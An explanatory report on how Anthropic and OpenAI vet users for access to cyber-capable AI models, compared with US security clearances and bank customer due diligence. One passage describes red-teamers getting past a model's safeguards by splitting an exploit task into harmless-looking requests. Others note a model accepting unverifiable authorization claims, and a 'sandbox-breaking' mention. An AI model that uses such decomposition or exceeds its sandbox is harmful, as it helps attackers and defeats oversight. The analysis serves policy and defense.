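# Using Security Clearance Factors and Bank Customer Checks to Decide Who Gets Cyber-Capable AI Models

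## What an access decision has to settle

A cyber-capable model is an AI model that can find or exploit flaws in software well enough for its developer to restrict some of its uses. During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI, the American companies behind the Claude and GPT models, began to relax those restrictions for people and organizations they had vetted. Such a program is usually called trusted access. Deciding whom to trust with something dangerous is an old problem. The US government decides who may see its secrets, and banks decide which customers may move money through them. Both work from written criteria and have decades of experience and a record of failures. How much an AI developer can borrow from either depends on what its own decision has to settle.

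### What the models can do

A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is the code or input that uses it. Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills, as the research group Epoch AI stresses in its analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from spring 2026.

Current models are good at finding vulnerabilities. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest model for security work, rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 publicly known vulnerabilities. It also finds new ones. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery figures of Mythos 5.1, which is only two months older.

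Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 gives the most detailed figures on exploits. Anthropic gave the model five attempts at each of 50 categories of crashes in an outdated version of Firefox, asking it to turn the crash into an exploit that reads a secret file and copies it elsewhere. The model succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts, compared with 131 for Claude Opus 5. The testers had removed the browser's process sandbox, the layer that confines a compromised page, so the result overstates the danger to someone running an ordinary browser. In a test on Chrome's JavaScript engine with several defenses switched on, the model gained full control in 222 of 410 runs. It did much worse when it had to find and exploit a flaw in fully patched open-source software without hints, achieving the most serious grade of exploit on 17 of roughly 830 starting points.

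Carrying out a whole attack is a further step. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes tests of Mythos Preview by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The model completed a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation in 3 of 10. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with a foothold inside. In September, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 still needed human input to carry out a large operation, but noted that it was getting closer to not needing it. As long as people have to do part of the work, it matters a good deal who is using the model.

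### Why a request does not identify the user

Much cybersecurity work is dual-use, meaning that defenders and attackers both do it. A security team has to find a flaw before repairing it, and often has to write an exploit to learn whether the flaw is serious. Companies hire penetration testers to break into their networks using the same steps a criminal would. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to patch them or break into a system that runs the code.

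The main difference between the two is permission. OpenAI bars customers in its program from unauthorized access and exploitation, but allows authorized security testing. Permission is usually recorded in a contract or an email outside the conversation, so when a user claims that a test is authorized, the model usually cannot check. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorization somewhat more readily than Opus 5 did.

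Developers therefore look for features of a request that tend to go with attack or defense. Anthropic lets all its users search for vulnerabilities in source code, which is what programmers write. It blocks the same search in compiled programs, which are what companies ship, because attackers are more likely than defenders to lack the source code. This rule blocks some legitimate work, since Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine a compiled program. It can also let attackers through, since criminals can get the source code of open-source software as easily as anyone else.

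A patient user can also hide the purpose of a job by splitting it into smaller requests. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to attack the safeguards on its general-release model, Claude Fable 5.1, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests and never got a working exploit from Fable alone. In ten sessions, the testers split the task into requests that each looked defensive or educational, and never showed Fable the target or the overall aim. Four of those sessions ended in an exploit after a weaker model supplied the missing steps. Anthropic expects that weaker models would do about as well unaided, so the practical harm was probably slight. But the policy allowed every piece that Fable supplied. A filter on requests cannot do much about that, which is the main argument for learning something about the person who sends them.

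### What the developer controls

The Claude and GPT models that these programs cover run on servers that the developer or a cloud company operates, and users reach them only by sending requests. This gives the developer two controls: which model a user may reach, and which requests the safeguards block. (Anyone can download an open-weight model, and its developer keeps neither control after release.)

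At Anthropic the two controls are hard to tell apart. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has the stronger safeguards, but direct access to Mythos requires an application, which is in effect a request for looser safeguards. According to the system card for the 5.1 versions, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by examining the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a request. The probe passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate model, and the two verdicts together determine whether to block it. When Fable is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives its users no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 would.

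Without that, the filter constantly blocks a security professional's work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the safeguards on its general models block most cyber work. The company chose a wide safety margin for Fable 5.1, knowing it would stop some harmless requests. That margin has since narrowed, and Pogorelec reports about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks in early testing of Fable 5.2.

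A developer can also share the capability without giving users direct access to the model. Claude Security, a product that scans a company's code and suggests repairs, runs on Mythos 5.2, and every customer on Anthropic's Enterprise plan can use it without special vetting. A developer needs to know less about users when the product limits what they can do. Direct access comes in levels for the same reason. Each level, or access tier, has its own permitted uses and admission criteria. Some uses are prohibited at every tier, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks under the rules of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

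### Two older systems

A US security clearance protects classified information, meaning secrets whose disclosure would damage national security. A government agency decides whether a named person is eligible to see such information, up to a given level. Officials called adjudicators apply 13 factors, known as the adjudicative guidelines, from Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD 4). The factors include foreign ties, debts, drug use and past handling of protected information. Under the whole-person concept, adjudicators weigh the favorable and unfavorable facts together, and they resolve any remaining doubt in favor of national security. Even an eligible person may see particular information only if they need it for their job.

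Customer due diligence (CDD) protects the financial system from people who would use it to launder money, finance terrorism or evade sanctions. A bank must identify its customer and, if the customer is a company, generally also the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. It must also understand what the account is for and monitor how the customer uses it. This process is commonly called know your customer (KYC), though people often mean only the identity check. The bank, a private company, decides whether to accept the customer, how risky the customer is and how closely to monitor them. It makes these decisions under a legal duty, and regulators examine how well it does so.

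Clearance vetting starts from a known person, because a government agency or contractor has to sponsor each candidate. This limits the pool to people whom somebody wants to employ. The candidate consents to a search of police, credit and employment records, and investigators may interview acquaintances. Banks deal with millions of strangers, so they sort customers by risk, check most of them only lightly at the start, and then rely on monitoring. An AI developer's position is closer to a bank's. Anthropic aims to answer applications for its lowest tier in two days, which is too short a time to interview an applicant's acquaintances.

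The developer also has less law to rely on than a bank does. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, describes access standards as fragmented and set ad hoc by each AI company.

A model provider can see more of what its users do than a clearance office or a bank can. A clearance office learns little about what people do with a secret after they have read it. A bank sees the amount of a payment and where it went, but rarely the crime behind it. A model provider's systems process every request in full and can screen it before any answer goes out. The provider can also cut a user off between requests, although the user keeps any exploit the model has already written. The provider's view is still incomplete, because some organizations have exemptions from data retention, which limits later review, and a user can spread a task over several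 companies' models, much as the Trajectory testers did.

### The two errors and who pays for them

Vetting can refuse an applicant who would not have misused access (a false refusal) or admit one who goes on to misuse it (a missed misuser). The developers expect both errors. An earlier version of the help page for Anthropic's program warned that the company would occasionally decline eligible applications by mistake, and OpenAI tells enterprise applicants that it does not expect its measures to prevent all misuse.

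A false refusal first harms the applicant, through slower work or a lost contract. It also harms the people whose systems the applicant would have protected, probably without their knowing it. They may already be badly exposed. Anthropic (2026) announced a program for defenders of power grids, water systems and open-source software, and describes these defenders as severely short of resources, while state-sponsored attackers have spent years gaining footholds in such systems.

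When screening misses a misuser, most of the harm falls on the victims of the attack, who had no part in the access decision. RUSI describes a case from late 2025 in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used a commercially available model and its own tooling to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. A misuser with trusted access would face fewer restrictions from the start.

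A clearance agency protects its own government's secrets, so a bad decision harms the institution that made it. Banks and AI developers screen their paying customers to protect other people. A developer loses some revenue when it refuses a legitimate customer and some reputation when someone it approved is found to have misused the model, but it never bears the whole loss, so its commercial interest is a poor guide to balancing the two errors. Mistaken approvals are also easier to notice, because an attack may make the news, while nobody can observe what a refused applicant would have done with access. This probably pushes a cautious decision-maker, especially a government, to refuse too many applicants. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic was unsure how to comply and suspended access for every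 customer, though nearly all of them were presumably harmless.

The harm from wrongly refusing a defender or approving an attacker also depends on what other models they can use. A refused defender can still use the general models, and a refused attacker can use an open-weight one. RUSI finds that open-weight models have come much closer to the best closed models on cyber benchmarks, though the closed models are still better at the hardest exploitation work. As that advantage shrinks, both errors do less harm.

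Three quantities determine how often the errors occur. The base rate is the share of all applicants who would misuse access. The detection rate is the share of would-be misusers whom a check catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless applicants whom it flags. Making a check stricter usually raises both the detection rate and the false-alarm rate, so it catches more misusers but also turns away more harmless people. Only a better check improves one rate without worsening the other. Where misusers are rare, even a good check can refuse many harmless people for each misuser it stops. The base rate depends on who applies, which changes with the program's design. An invitation to established testing firms will attract different applicants than a form open to anyone with a passport and a phone.

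### Four questions that criteria can answer

No check measures whether an applicant intends to misuse a model. Each criterion gives evidence on a narrower question, and four of these questions are worth considering separately because an applicant can pass three and fail the fourth.

An access decision first has to settle who the applicant is, including whether the identity is real and what record comes with it. Anthropic requires individuals to have a government photo ID ready and may ask for a live selfie. It asks organizations for a legal name, an address and a registration number. These checks establish that somebody exists and is present, but they reveal little about how that person has behaved. Most of the effort in a clearance investigation goes into examining that behavior.

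The developer also has to ask who controls the applicant, because a genuine, properly registered company may take orders from someone who would be refused access. Banks trace beneficial owners for this reason. The US government checks for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a company seeks a facility clearance, which lets it work on classified contracts. Individuals can also be controlled, through debts, threats or relatives abroad, which is part of why clearance adjudicators consider these factors.

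The developer has to check the applicant's purpose separately, because even an independent, well-identified firm may want to do work that its tier does not cover, or may want the model for clients the developer knows nothing about. Anthropic requires a separate approval before a member of its program does security work for customers. Similarly, banks must understand what an account is for, and clearance holders may see particular information only if they need it.

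Finally, the decision has to settle whether the applicant can keep the access secure. If an honest but careless company has its credentials stolen, the thief can use the model under the company's name, with the same loosened filter. Even at its lowest tier, Anthropic requires organizations to attest that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys, the codes software uses to log in to the model, at least every seven days. This requirement relies on the organization's word. Clearance adjudicators weigh a person's record of handling protected information and using computer systems, which is also relevant here. Customer due diligence offers little guidance, because a bank doesn't give its customers a capability that a thief could use against outsiders in quite this way.

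## How developers and the US government choose users now

Anthropic began by choosing its users itself. In April 2026 it gave roughly 50 organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. They included Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access* (2026). On June 2 it added about 150 more, based in over 15 countries. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on the code of any of the new organizations could be catastrophic. The company estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. Each also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

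Choosing users by importance identifies the defenders who most need the model, but it doesn't show whether their staff would misuse it. It probably still kept the base rate of misuse very low, because a company whose software serves 100 million people is unlikely to be a front for criminals, although it may employ a criminal.

The invited partners used the model to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). But Anthropic expected that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and software maintainers would eventually need such capabilities, too many to invite one by one. It already ran the Cyber Verification Program, which took applications and loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models. On October 6, Anthropic launched an expanded version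 that combines the two programs and has three access tiers, all of which include the Mythos models.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Defense Access is for security operations, incident response, malware analysis and checking whether suspected vulnerabilities are real. Both individuals and organizations can apply, and Anthropic sets no default limit on the number of users. On its Team plan, approval automatically covers everyone in the organization.

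Red Team Access adds penetration testing, exploit development and the building of offensive tools. A red team attacks an organization's systems with permission, to test its defenses. Only organizations can apply, for up to 75 users. Specialized Access, for up to 25 users, covers offensive testing of critical systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfers. To qualify, a company has to show that it has authority to test such systems and list the work it cannot do under Red Team Access. Running a power grid is not enough by itself, and Anthropic steers most infrastructure operators to the Defense tier.

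Anthropic verifies the organization and the person who submits the application, but it does not appear to vet other users individually. An administrator can add people later without a new application if they meet the tier's security requirements. For Red Team and Specialized Access, they must also belong to the team named in the original application. The security requirements for these two higher tiers include background checks, which the organization attests that it carries out. Anthropic does not specify what a check must cover or what result should exclude someone. The employer therefore judges each person's character, whereas the government makes that judgment itself when it grants a security clearance. Relying on employers saves Anthropic work, and an employer usually knows its staff better than Anthropic could. This approach fails when the company itself is the problem, because Anthropic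 is then relying on that company's own word.

The other security requirements rise with the tier:

- **Defense.** Multi-factor authentication and weekly replacement of API keys are enough for now. From December 15, 2026 applicants will need a login method that resists phishing, and Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived keys.
- **Red Team.** Applicants already need phishing-resistant logins. They must also use company accounts and company-controlled devices, and control outbound network traffic.
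- **Specialized.** Applicants need all of this plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection.

Anthropic can enforce some of these rules through its developer console, which keeps a workspace inactive until its settings comply. At the two higher tiers, API keys must be turned off entirely. Anthropic cannot use console settings to confirm that a background check took place.

### The evidence for offensive work

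For Red Team Access, Anthropic publishes the evidence it wants from each kind of applicant. An in-house red team has to prove that its company runs a real security program. It can do so with a current certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security, with the cybersecurity section of the company's latest annual report, or with a bug bounty program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws and has run for at least a year. The team also gives its name, lead and approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It has to show skill through certifications, public work such as research or conference talks, or a redacted test report. A government red team supplies the same evidence, except proof of a security program. Anthropic does not specify which governments' teams it will accept.

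An established testing firm needs only one item, in its own name:

- a testing accreditation, such as one from the industry body CREST
- full membership in FIRST, an association of incident-response teams
- authority to assign CVE numbers, the catalog numbers of publicly known vulnerabilities
- a recent CVE credit for finding a vulnerability

A smaller firm with none of these must show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, at least two certified testers, and a statement of work, test report or client reference from the past year.

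Some of these routes are easier than others. A CVE credit shows only that someone at the firm found and reported a flaw. These credits are probably getting easier to earn, since anyone can search source code with Anthropic's general models. A new company with one credit could face less paperwork than an older firm whose findings all belong to its clients. But Anthropic warns that fitting a category does not guarantee approval, so its reviewers can presumably ask for more.

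Much of this evidence concerns competence, which attackers and defenders can both have. It helps expose impostors because third parties issue the certificates, and Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently, such as public registries, to a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot. But a skilled attacker will pass a test of skill more easily than a harmless beginner. The confirmation that each security test has advance approval is more useful for telling attack from defense, but Anthropic relies mainly on the applicant's word for it.

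Testing firms do not have to give that confirmation, although they are the applicants whose work is attacking other people's systems. Anthropic's first approval covers only an organization's own systems and independent research, so work for clients requires a second application. In it, a firm can apply to run a managed service, in which its staff use the model and the client receives only finished work. The firm describes how the service runs, who operates the model and what customers receive, and a company officer signs off. The list of things to prepare does not include the clients' identities. Anthropic also accepts applications for defensive products whose users cannot direct the model, but not yet for products that let customers prompt it.

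Anthropic aims to decide Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand is currently slowing reviews. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier get access to that tier while they wait.

### OpenAI's Daybreak

OpenAI's program, originally called Trusted Access for Cyber, is now called Daybreak. It has two parts, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorized penetration testing, exploit development and similar work. Organizations can apply for either. Individuals can apply only for Blue, although a few have Red access as an exception.

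Red access permits far more than Blue access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the company's models complied with advanced requests, such as building a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general model, completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a specialized model available through Red, completed 95.0%. OpenAI built this test around high-risk requests, so it understates how much Blue helps with ordinary defensive work, but admission to Red is still the decision that matters most for misuse.

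Blue now also offers less on the newest models. In June the lower level of OpenAI's program loosened the safeguards on GPT-5.5, then a current model. Today the GPT-6.2 models keep their standard safeguards for Blue users, and only Red loosens them. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, the most recent specialized model, is in effect a third tier, because it requires a further approval on top of Red. Organizations that use GPT-6 Cyber through the API must also call it from network addresses on an approved list.

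OpenAI says it considers four factors: identity and trust verification, "risk considerations", the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Applicants can learn little from a term as vague as "risk considerations". The fourth factor concerns benefit, as Glasswing's test of importance did. OpenAI may ask organizations about their cybersecurity capabilities and planned work, but its help pages contain no list of accepted evidence like Anthropic's. This gives its reviewers more room for judgment and makes their decisions harder for outsiders to check.

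OpenAI is much more specific about the security of individual accounts. Applicants must be at least 18, have a paid plan and turn on a setting that disables passwords and emailed or texted login codes. They must also register a hardware security key, a device that holds a cryptographic secret, before starting the identity check. OpenAI accepts only certified keys whose secret cannot leave the device, and has ruled out two key models by name. It does not offer Daybreak in every region.

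A hardware key makes a stolen password useless and an account more awkward to sell or share, but it doesn't screen for the owner's intentions. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its identity verification process, removed access from the affected Blue users and told them to reapply.

For organizations, OpenAI checks the signer's identity and basic company information, then relies heavily on the customer's contractual promises. The customer warrants that its application is true and agrees to report any material change. A false answer counts as a material breach. The customer may give access only to its own personnel who need it, and it is responsible for everything they do with the approved credentials. It may not use the service to help sanctioned entities or known malicious cyber actors. If someone uses its credentials in breach of the terms and a third party wins damages from OpenAI,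 the customer must pay those damages, without the usual cap on its liability.

That last term gives a solvent company a strong reason to supervise its testers, but a shell company with no assets has little to lose by signing. The contract therefore works best on the applicants who were least likely to cause trouble.

Government applicants sign additional terms that allow them and their contractors to use the models only for defensive work that supports an approved government mission or protected infrastructure. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) describes a separate program for partners that work on behalf of clients, including Accenture and CrowdStrike. These partners use the models themselves and do not give their clients access.

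### The government's part

On June 2, hours after Anthropic announced an expansion of Glasswing, the Trump administration signed Executive Order 14409 on AI security. Greg Otto, editor-in-chief of the news site CyberScoop, describes the order as scaled back. It sets up a voluntary framework for developers to submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before public release. The review covers the model and does not by itself settle who should be allowed to use it.

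Later that month the government did intervene over users, based on their nationality. The Commerce Department's directive against foreign nationals led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone on June 12. According to Red Hot Cyber, a cybersecurity news site, the suspension covered all the Glasswing partners. Anthropic had announced most of those partners ten days earlier, after weeks of collaboration with the government.

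Nationality matters in clearances too. Normally only US citizens can hold one, and adjudicators then weigh each candidate's foreign ties together with other factors. The directive had a nationality test but no such individual review.

Access returned selectively, and Red Hot Cyber reported that critical US organizations had regained it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) shows that Claude Security was running on Mythos 5 by August 21. Direct access to the model was still more limited, and Anthropic was extending it through Glasswing, in collaboration with the government, to organizations that protected critical infrastructure and met strict security requirements.

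The June ban no longer governs ordinary access. Anyone can use the current Fable model, and Anthropic's published rules for the verification program contain no citizenship requirement. The US government still reviews every application for the Specialized tier, which existing Glasswing members are joining, together with Anthropic. Anthropic does not explain what officials check, whether they can veto an applicant or whether a foreign company starts at a disadvantage. The government has also published no criteria for its list of "trusted partners" for advanced models. Applicants for the most dangerous permissions therefore know the least about how they will be judged. Candidates for security clearances can read the guidelines used to judge them, and the same guidelines apply even at the highest level.

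### The criteria by the question they answer

The table sorts the published criteria by what they help establish. In the last column, "bank" means a part of customer due diligence, and "clearance" means one of the adjudicative guidelines or a closely related rule, such as need to know. The table omits OpenAI's "risk considerations" because the company does not define them.

| Question | Criterion | Who applies it | Resembles |
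|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Identity check on the applicant | Both | Bank |
| Identity | Company name, address, registration and similar details | Both | Bank |
| Identity | Registration at least a year old | Anthropic, for smaller testing firms | Bank, loosely |
| Identity | Listing in a sector registry | Anthropic, for infrastructure operators' red teams | Bank |
| Identity | Minimum age of 18 | OpenAI, for individuals | Neither |
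| Identity | Supported region | OpenAI | Bank (country risk) |
| Identity | Background checks on staff | Anthropic, at the two higher tiers | Clearance, but the employer does them |
| Control | Applicant has authority to act for the organization | Both | Bank |
| Control | No help to sanctioned entities or known malicious actors | OpenAI | Bank, but only as a promise |
| Control | Joint review with the US government | Anthropic, for Specialized Access | Clearance, as far as anyone can tell |
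| Purpose | Description of the intended work | Both | Bank |
| Purpose | Advance approval of each test | Anthropic, for in-house and government red teams | Neither |
| Purpose | Work that a lower tier does not allow | Anthropic, for Specialized Access | Clearance (need to know) |
| Purpose | Limits on which staff get access | Both | Clearance (need to know) |
| Purpose | Separate arrangements for clients' work | Both | Bank |
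| Purpose | Benefit to wider cybersecurity | OpenAI | Neither |
| Competence | Certifications, accreditations, CVE credits, published work, test reports | Anthropic, for Red Team Access | Neither |
| Competence | The organization's cybersecurity capabilities | OpenAI | Neither |
| Security | Proof of a company security program | Anthropic, for in-house red teams | Clearance, loosely |
| Security | Strong logins, hardware keys, limits on API keys | Both, in different combinations | Clearance, loosely |
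| Security | Controlled devices or networks | Anthropic, at the two higher tiers; OpenAI, for GPT-6 Cyber | Clearance, loosely |
| Security | Duty to report changes and suspected unauthorized use | OpenAI | Clearance (self-reporting) |

Most of the identity checks come from banking. The security requirements loosely resemble clearance factors, but an adjudicator considers how a person has handled protected information and computer systems in the past, while the developers mostly look at how an account is set up today. Background checks are the only listed item aimed at past misconduct. Checks on competence have no real counterpart in either older system, because a clearance candidate's employer has already judged whether the candidate can do the job, and a bank has little reason to test its customers' skill.

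The criteria are weakest on who controls the applicant. Neither company's help pages mention beneficial owners or foreign ownership, which banks and officials reviewing facility clearances routinely check. The joint review for Specialized Access may well cover both. Red Team Access has no such review, so under the published criteria a properly registered firm with two certified testers and a good client reference could qualify for exploit development while taking orders from someone Anthropic would not approve.

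## Checking who the applicant is and who controls it

A bank that took on such a testing firm as a customer would have to ask who owns it. The duty comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body whose anti-money-laundering standards more than 180 countries have committed to follow. The central text, *Recommendation 10* from FATF's Caribbean sister body, CFATF, requires a bank to identify a customer and its beneficial owners and take reasonable steps to verify those owners. If the bank cannot, it must turn the customer away and consider reporting them to the authorities.

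### Identifying a person

A US bank collects a person's name, date of birth, address and an identification number, then compares them with evidence from an independent source. The evidence is usually a passport or driver's license, but the bank can also use databases such as credit records. Many banks add a liveness check for online applications to tie the document to the applicant. The applicant takes a selfie or short video, and software compares the face with the photo on the document and looks for signs that a living person is in front of the camera. The bank also compares the name with sanctions lists. Common names produce false matches, so someone has to investigate each match.

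FATF lets a bank open some accounts before it has finished verifying the customer, if waiting would disrupt normal business and the bank limits transactions in the meantime. An AI developer has less reason to allow this, because a user can keep an exploit after losing access.

AI developers use much the same process. OpenAI checks applicants through Persona, an identity verification company, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. The check covers a government ID and other signals, such as the health of the applicant's device. Users who lose access because they switched off the required account security have to verify their identity again.

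An identity check can pass an applicant who is using someone else's real identity. North Korea has placed IT workers in American companies this way to earn money for its government. In July 2025 a US court sentenced an Arizona woman to eight and a half years in prison for helping such workers. According to the Justice Department, the scheme used the stolen identities of 68 Americans, deceived 309 US businesses and brought in more than $17 million. KnowBe4, a security training company, reported in 2024 that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer after four video interviews and a clear background check. The company found out after his work computer began loading malware.

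These cases matter for Anthropic's two higher tiers, where employers carry out the background checks. A background check covers the record of the person the candidate claims to be, so if the identity is stolen, the result can be accurate but concern the wrong person. If that candidate joins an approved red team, they get the team's access. KnowBe4's experience suggests that even an honest company with security expertise can miss a stolen identity.

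The verification system can also malfunction. OpenAI withdrew some Daybreak Blue approvals because of a fault that it called its own error and apologized for. It has not said how many accounts were affected or what went wrong. The withdrawal suggests that the fault let in people the system had not properly checked. OpenAI reviews new applications from affected users under its current requirements and does not guarantee approval, so some legitimate users may lose access. The problem affected only individual Blue accounts, and Blue loosens the safeguards far less than Red does, so any resulting misuse was probably limited.

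### Tracing a company to its owners

To check a company, the bank first takes its legal name, address and registration number and looks it up in an official register. The bank also identifies the person filling in the forms and confirms that they have authority to act for the company. Then it has to find the owners. Companies often belong to other companies, so the bank traces the ownership back to individual people.

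In *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016), the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) gave banks a general duty to identify the people who own and control their corporate customers. Until then, American banks did not have to know who owned these customers, which allowed criminals to use the financial system anonymously. The current text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, contains two tests. Under the ownership test, the company names everyone who directly or indirectly owns at least 25% of its equity. Under the control test, it names one person with significant responsibility for running it, such as the chief executive. At most four people can each own 25%, so a company names between one and five people. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual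 for bank examiners, confirms that a company with no 25% owner names only the person who runs it.

Suppose a testing firm called Ridgeway opens an account. Ann owns 40% of it and a holding company owns the other 60%. Ben owns 50% of the holding company, Cara 30% and Dan 20%. The bank finds an indirect stake by multiplying the percentages along the chain.

| Person | Calculation | Stake in Ridgeway | Named as an owner? |
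|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Direct holding | 40% | Yes |
| Ben | 50% × 60% | 30% | Yes |
| Cara | 30% × 60% | 18% | No |
| Dan | 20% × 60% | 12% | No |

Now suppose an agreement among the holding company's shareholders lets Cara appoint its directors. The holding company has 60% of the votes at Ridgeway, so Cara can choose Ridgeway's board and, through the board, its chief executive. She has more power over the firm than Ann or Ben, but Ridgeway can satisfy the American rule by naming Ann, Ben and the chief executive. A 15% threshold would cover Cara here, but the agreement would give her the same power if she owned 5%.

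The rule also lets the person opening the account certify who the owners are, and the bank may accept this unless it knows of facts that cast doubt on it. The bank must then verify the identity of each person named, and may use photocopied documents to do so. It need not confirm that Ann owns 40% of Ridgeway or that the list of owners is complete.

Some customers don't have to name their owners, including companies listed on a stock exchange, banks and insurers, which other regulators already supervise. Nonprofits name only the person who runs them. If a trust owns 25% or more of a customer, the trustee counts as the owner, even if someone else receives the money.

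Ownership information also makes sanctions screening more useful. A company that isn't on a sanctions list may belong to someone who is, and the bank can find this out only if it has the owner's name. The Federal Register (2016) notice that introduced the American rule tells banks to use ownership information this way.

### How the ownership rules stand in 2026

The United States has been loosening its rules. In February, FinCEN stopped requiring banks to check a corporate customer's owners every time the customer opens another account. According to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026), banks must still check when the customer opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on earlier information, and when their own risk procedures call for it. The change is modest because an existing customer's owners are often the same as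 before.

The change in August was larger. Under the Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, about 32 million companies were supposed to report their owners to FinCEN, but a final rule has now permanently exempted American companies and American owners. FinCEN will also delete the information it had already collected about them, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, by Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues, reports that about 20,000 companies remain covered, all of them foreign companies registered to do business in the United States. Banks must still ask their corporate customers about ownership, but FinCEN has acknowledged that it has to revise that rule too.

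The European Union is moving the other way. Its new anti-money-laundering regulation keeps the 25% threshold, counts a stake of exactly 25%, and allows a threshold as low as 15% in high-risk sectors, as Baker McKenzie's *European Union new UBO rules come into force* (2026) explains ("UBO" stands for ultimate beneficial owner). It also has a separate control test, which applies alongside the ownership test and not only when no owner is found, according to Lexgo's *European Union new UBO rules come into force*. Cara's right to appoint the directors should therefore make her a beneficial owner whatever the size of her stake.

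Most of the regulation applies only from July 10, 2027. According to Bird & Bird's *EU AML Package*, member states had to adopt some of the accompanying rules on national ownership registers by July 2026. A European platform is to connect the registers. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority is also writing detailed standards and has missed some of its own deadlines. This will leave businesses less time to prepare, according to HSF Kramer's *What’s done, what’s due* (2026).

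No federal register lists the owners of most American applicants, so an AI developer that wants to know who owns an American testing firm will have to ask the firm and request evidence, such as its share register or shareholder agreements.

### How the clearance system handles foreign control

Companies need a facility clearance for classified contracts. The rules for these clearances are in Part 117 of title 32 of the federal regulations, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) applies them to defense contractors. A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) if a foreign interest has the power to direct its management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm its work on a classified contract.

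The assessment uses a form called the SF-328, as Holland & Knight's *A Comprehensive Overview of FOCI Mitigation* (2024) describes. On it, the company reports foreign stakes of 5% or more, foreign citizens in senior positions, and any power foreign parties have to appoint its board. It also reports contracts with foreign parties, debts to them, and substantial income from them. If Cara were foreign, Ridgeway would have to report both her stake and her right to appoint directors. The questions about money matter because a company may do what a large lender or customer wants even if they own none of its shares.

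A company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) cannot get a clearance until it has addressed that influence, but it can often do so without changing owners. Corporate Compliance Insights' *Navigating Foreign Ownership Mitigation* ranks five instruments by how far they intrude on the company. The mildest is a board resolution, used when a foreign shareholder has too few votes to elect a director. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British national who owns 10% of the voting stock. Next is a security control agreement, for a foreign investor who is entitled to a board seat but does not control the company. A special security agreement covers companies that a foreign owner does control. According to the US Army's *FOCI Mitigation Instruments*, an older guide, a special security agreement limits the company's access to classified information, while a security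 control agreement does not. The strictest instruments are voting trusts and proxy agreements, under which the foreign owner hands its voting rights to government-approved US citizens.

Foreign influence that doesn't come from ownership needs other measures. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the company can give independent directors specific oversight duties or set up a security committee of senior executives.

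FOCI mitigation lets the government use a good supplier while limiting what the foreign owner can direct or learn. The Commerce Department's June directive against foreign nationals offered no comparable way to reduce the risk and keep access. But under FOCI mitigation, a company may have to change how its board works and accept continuing supervision, which is easier for a large defense contractor than for a testing firm with ten employees.

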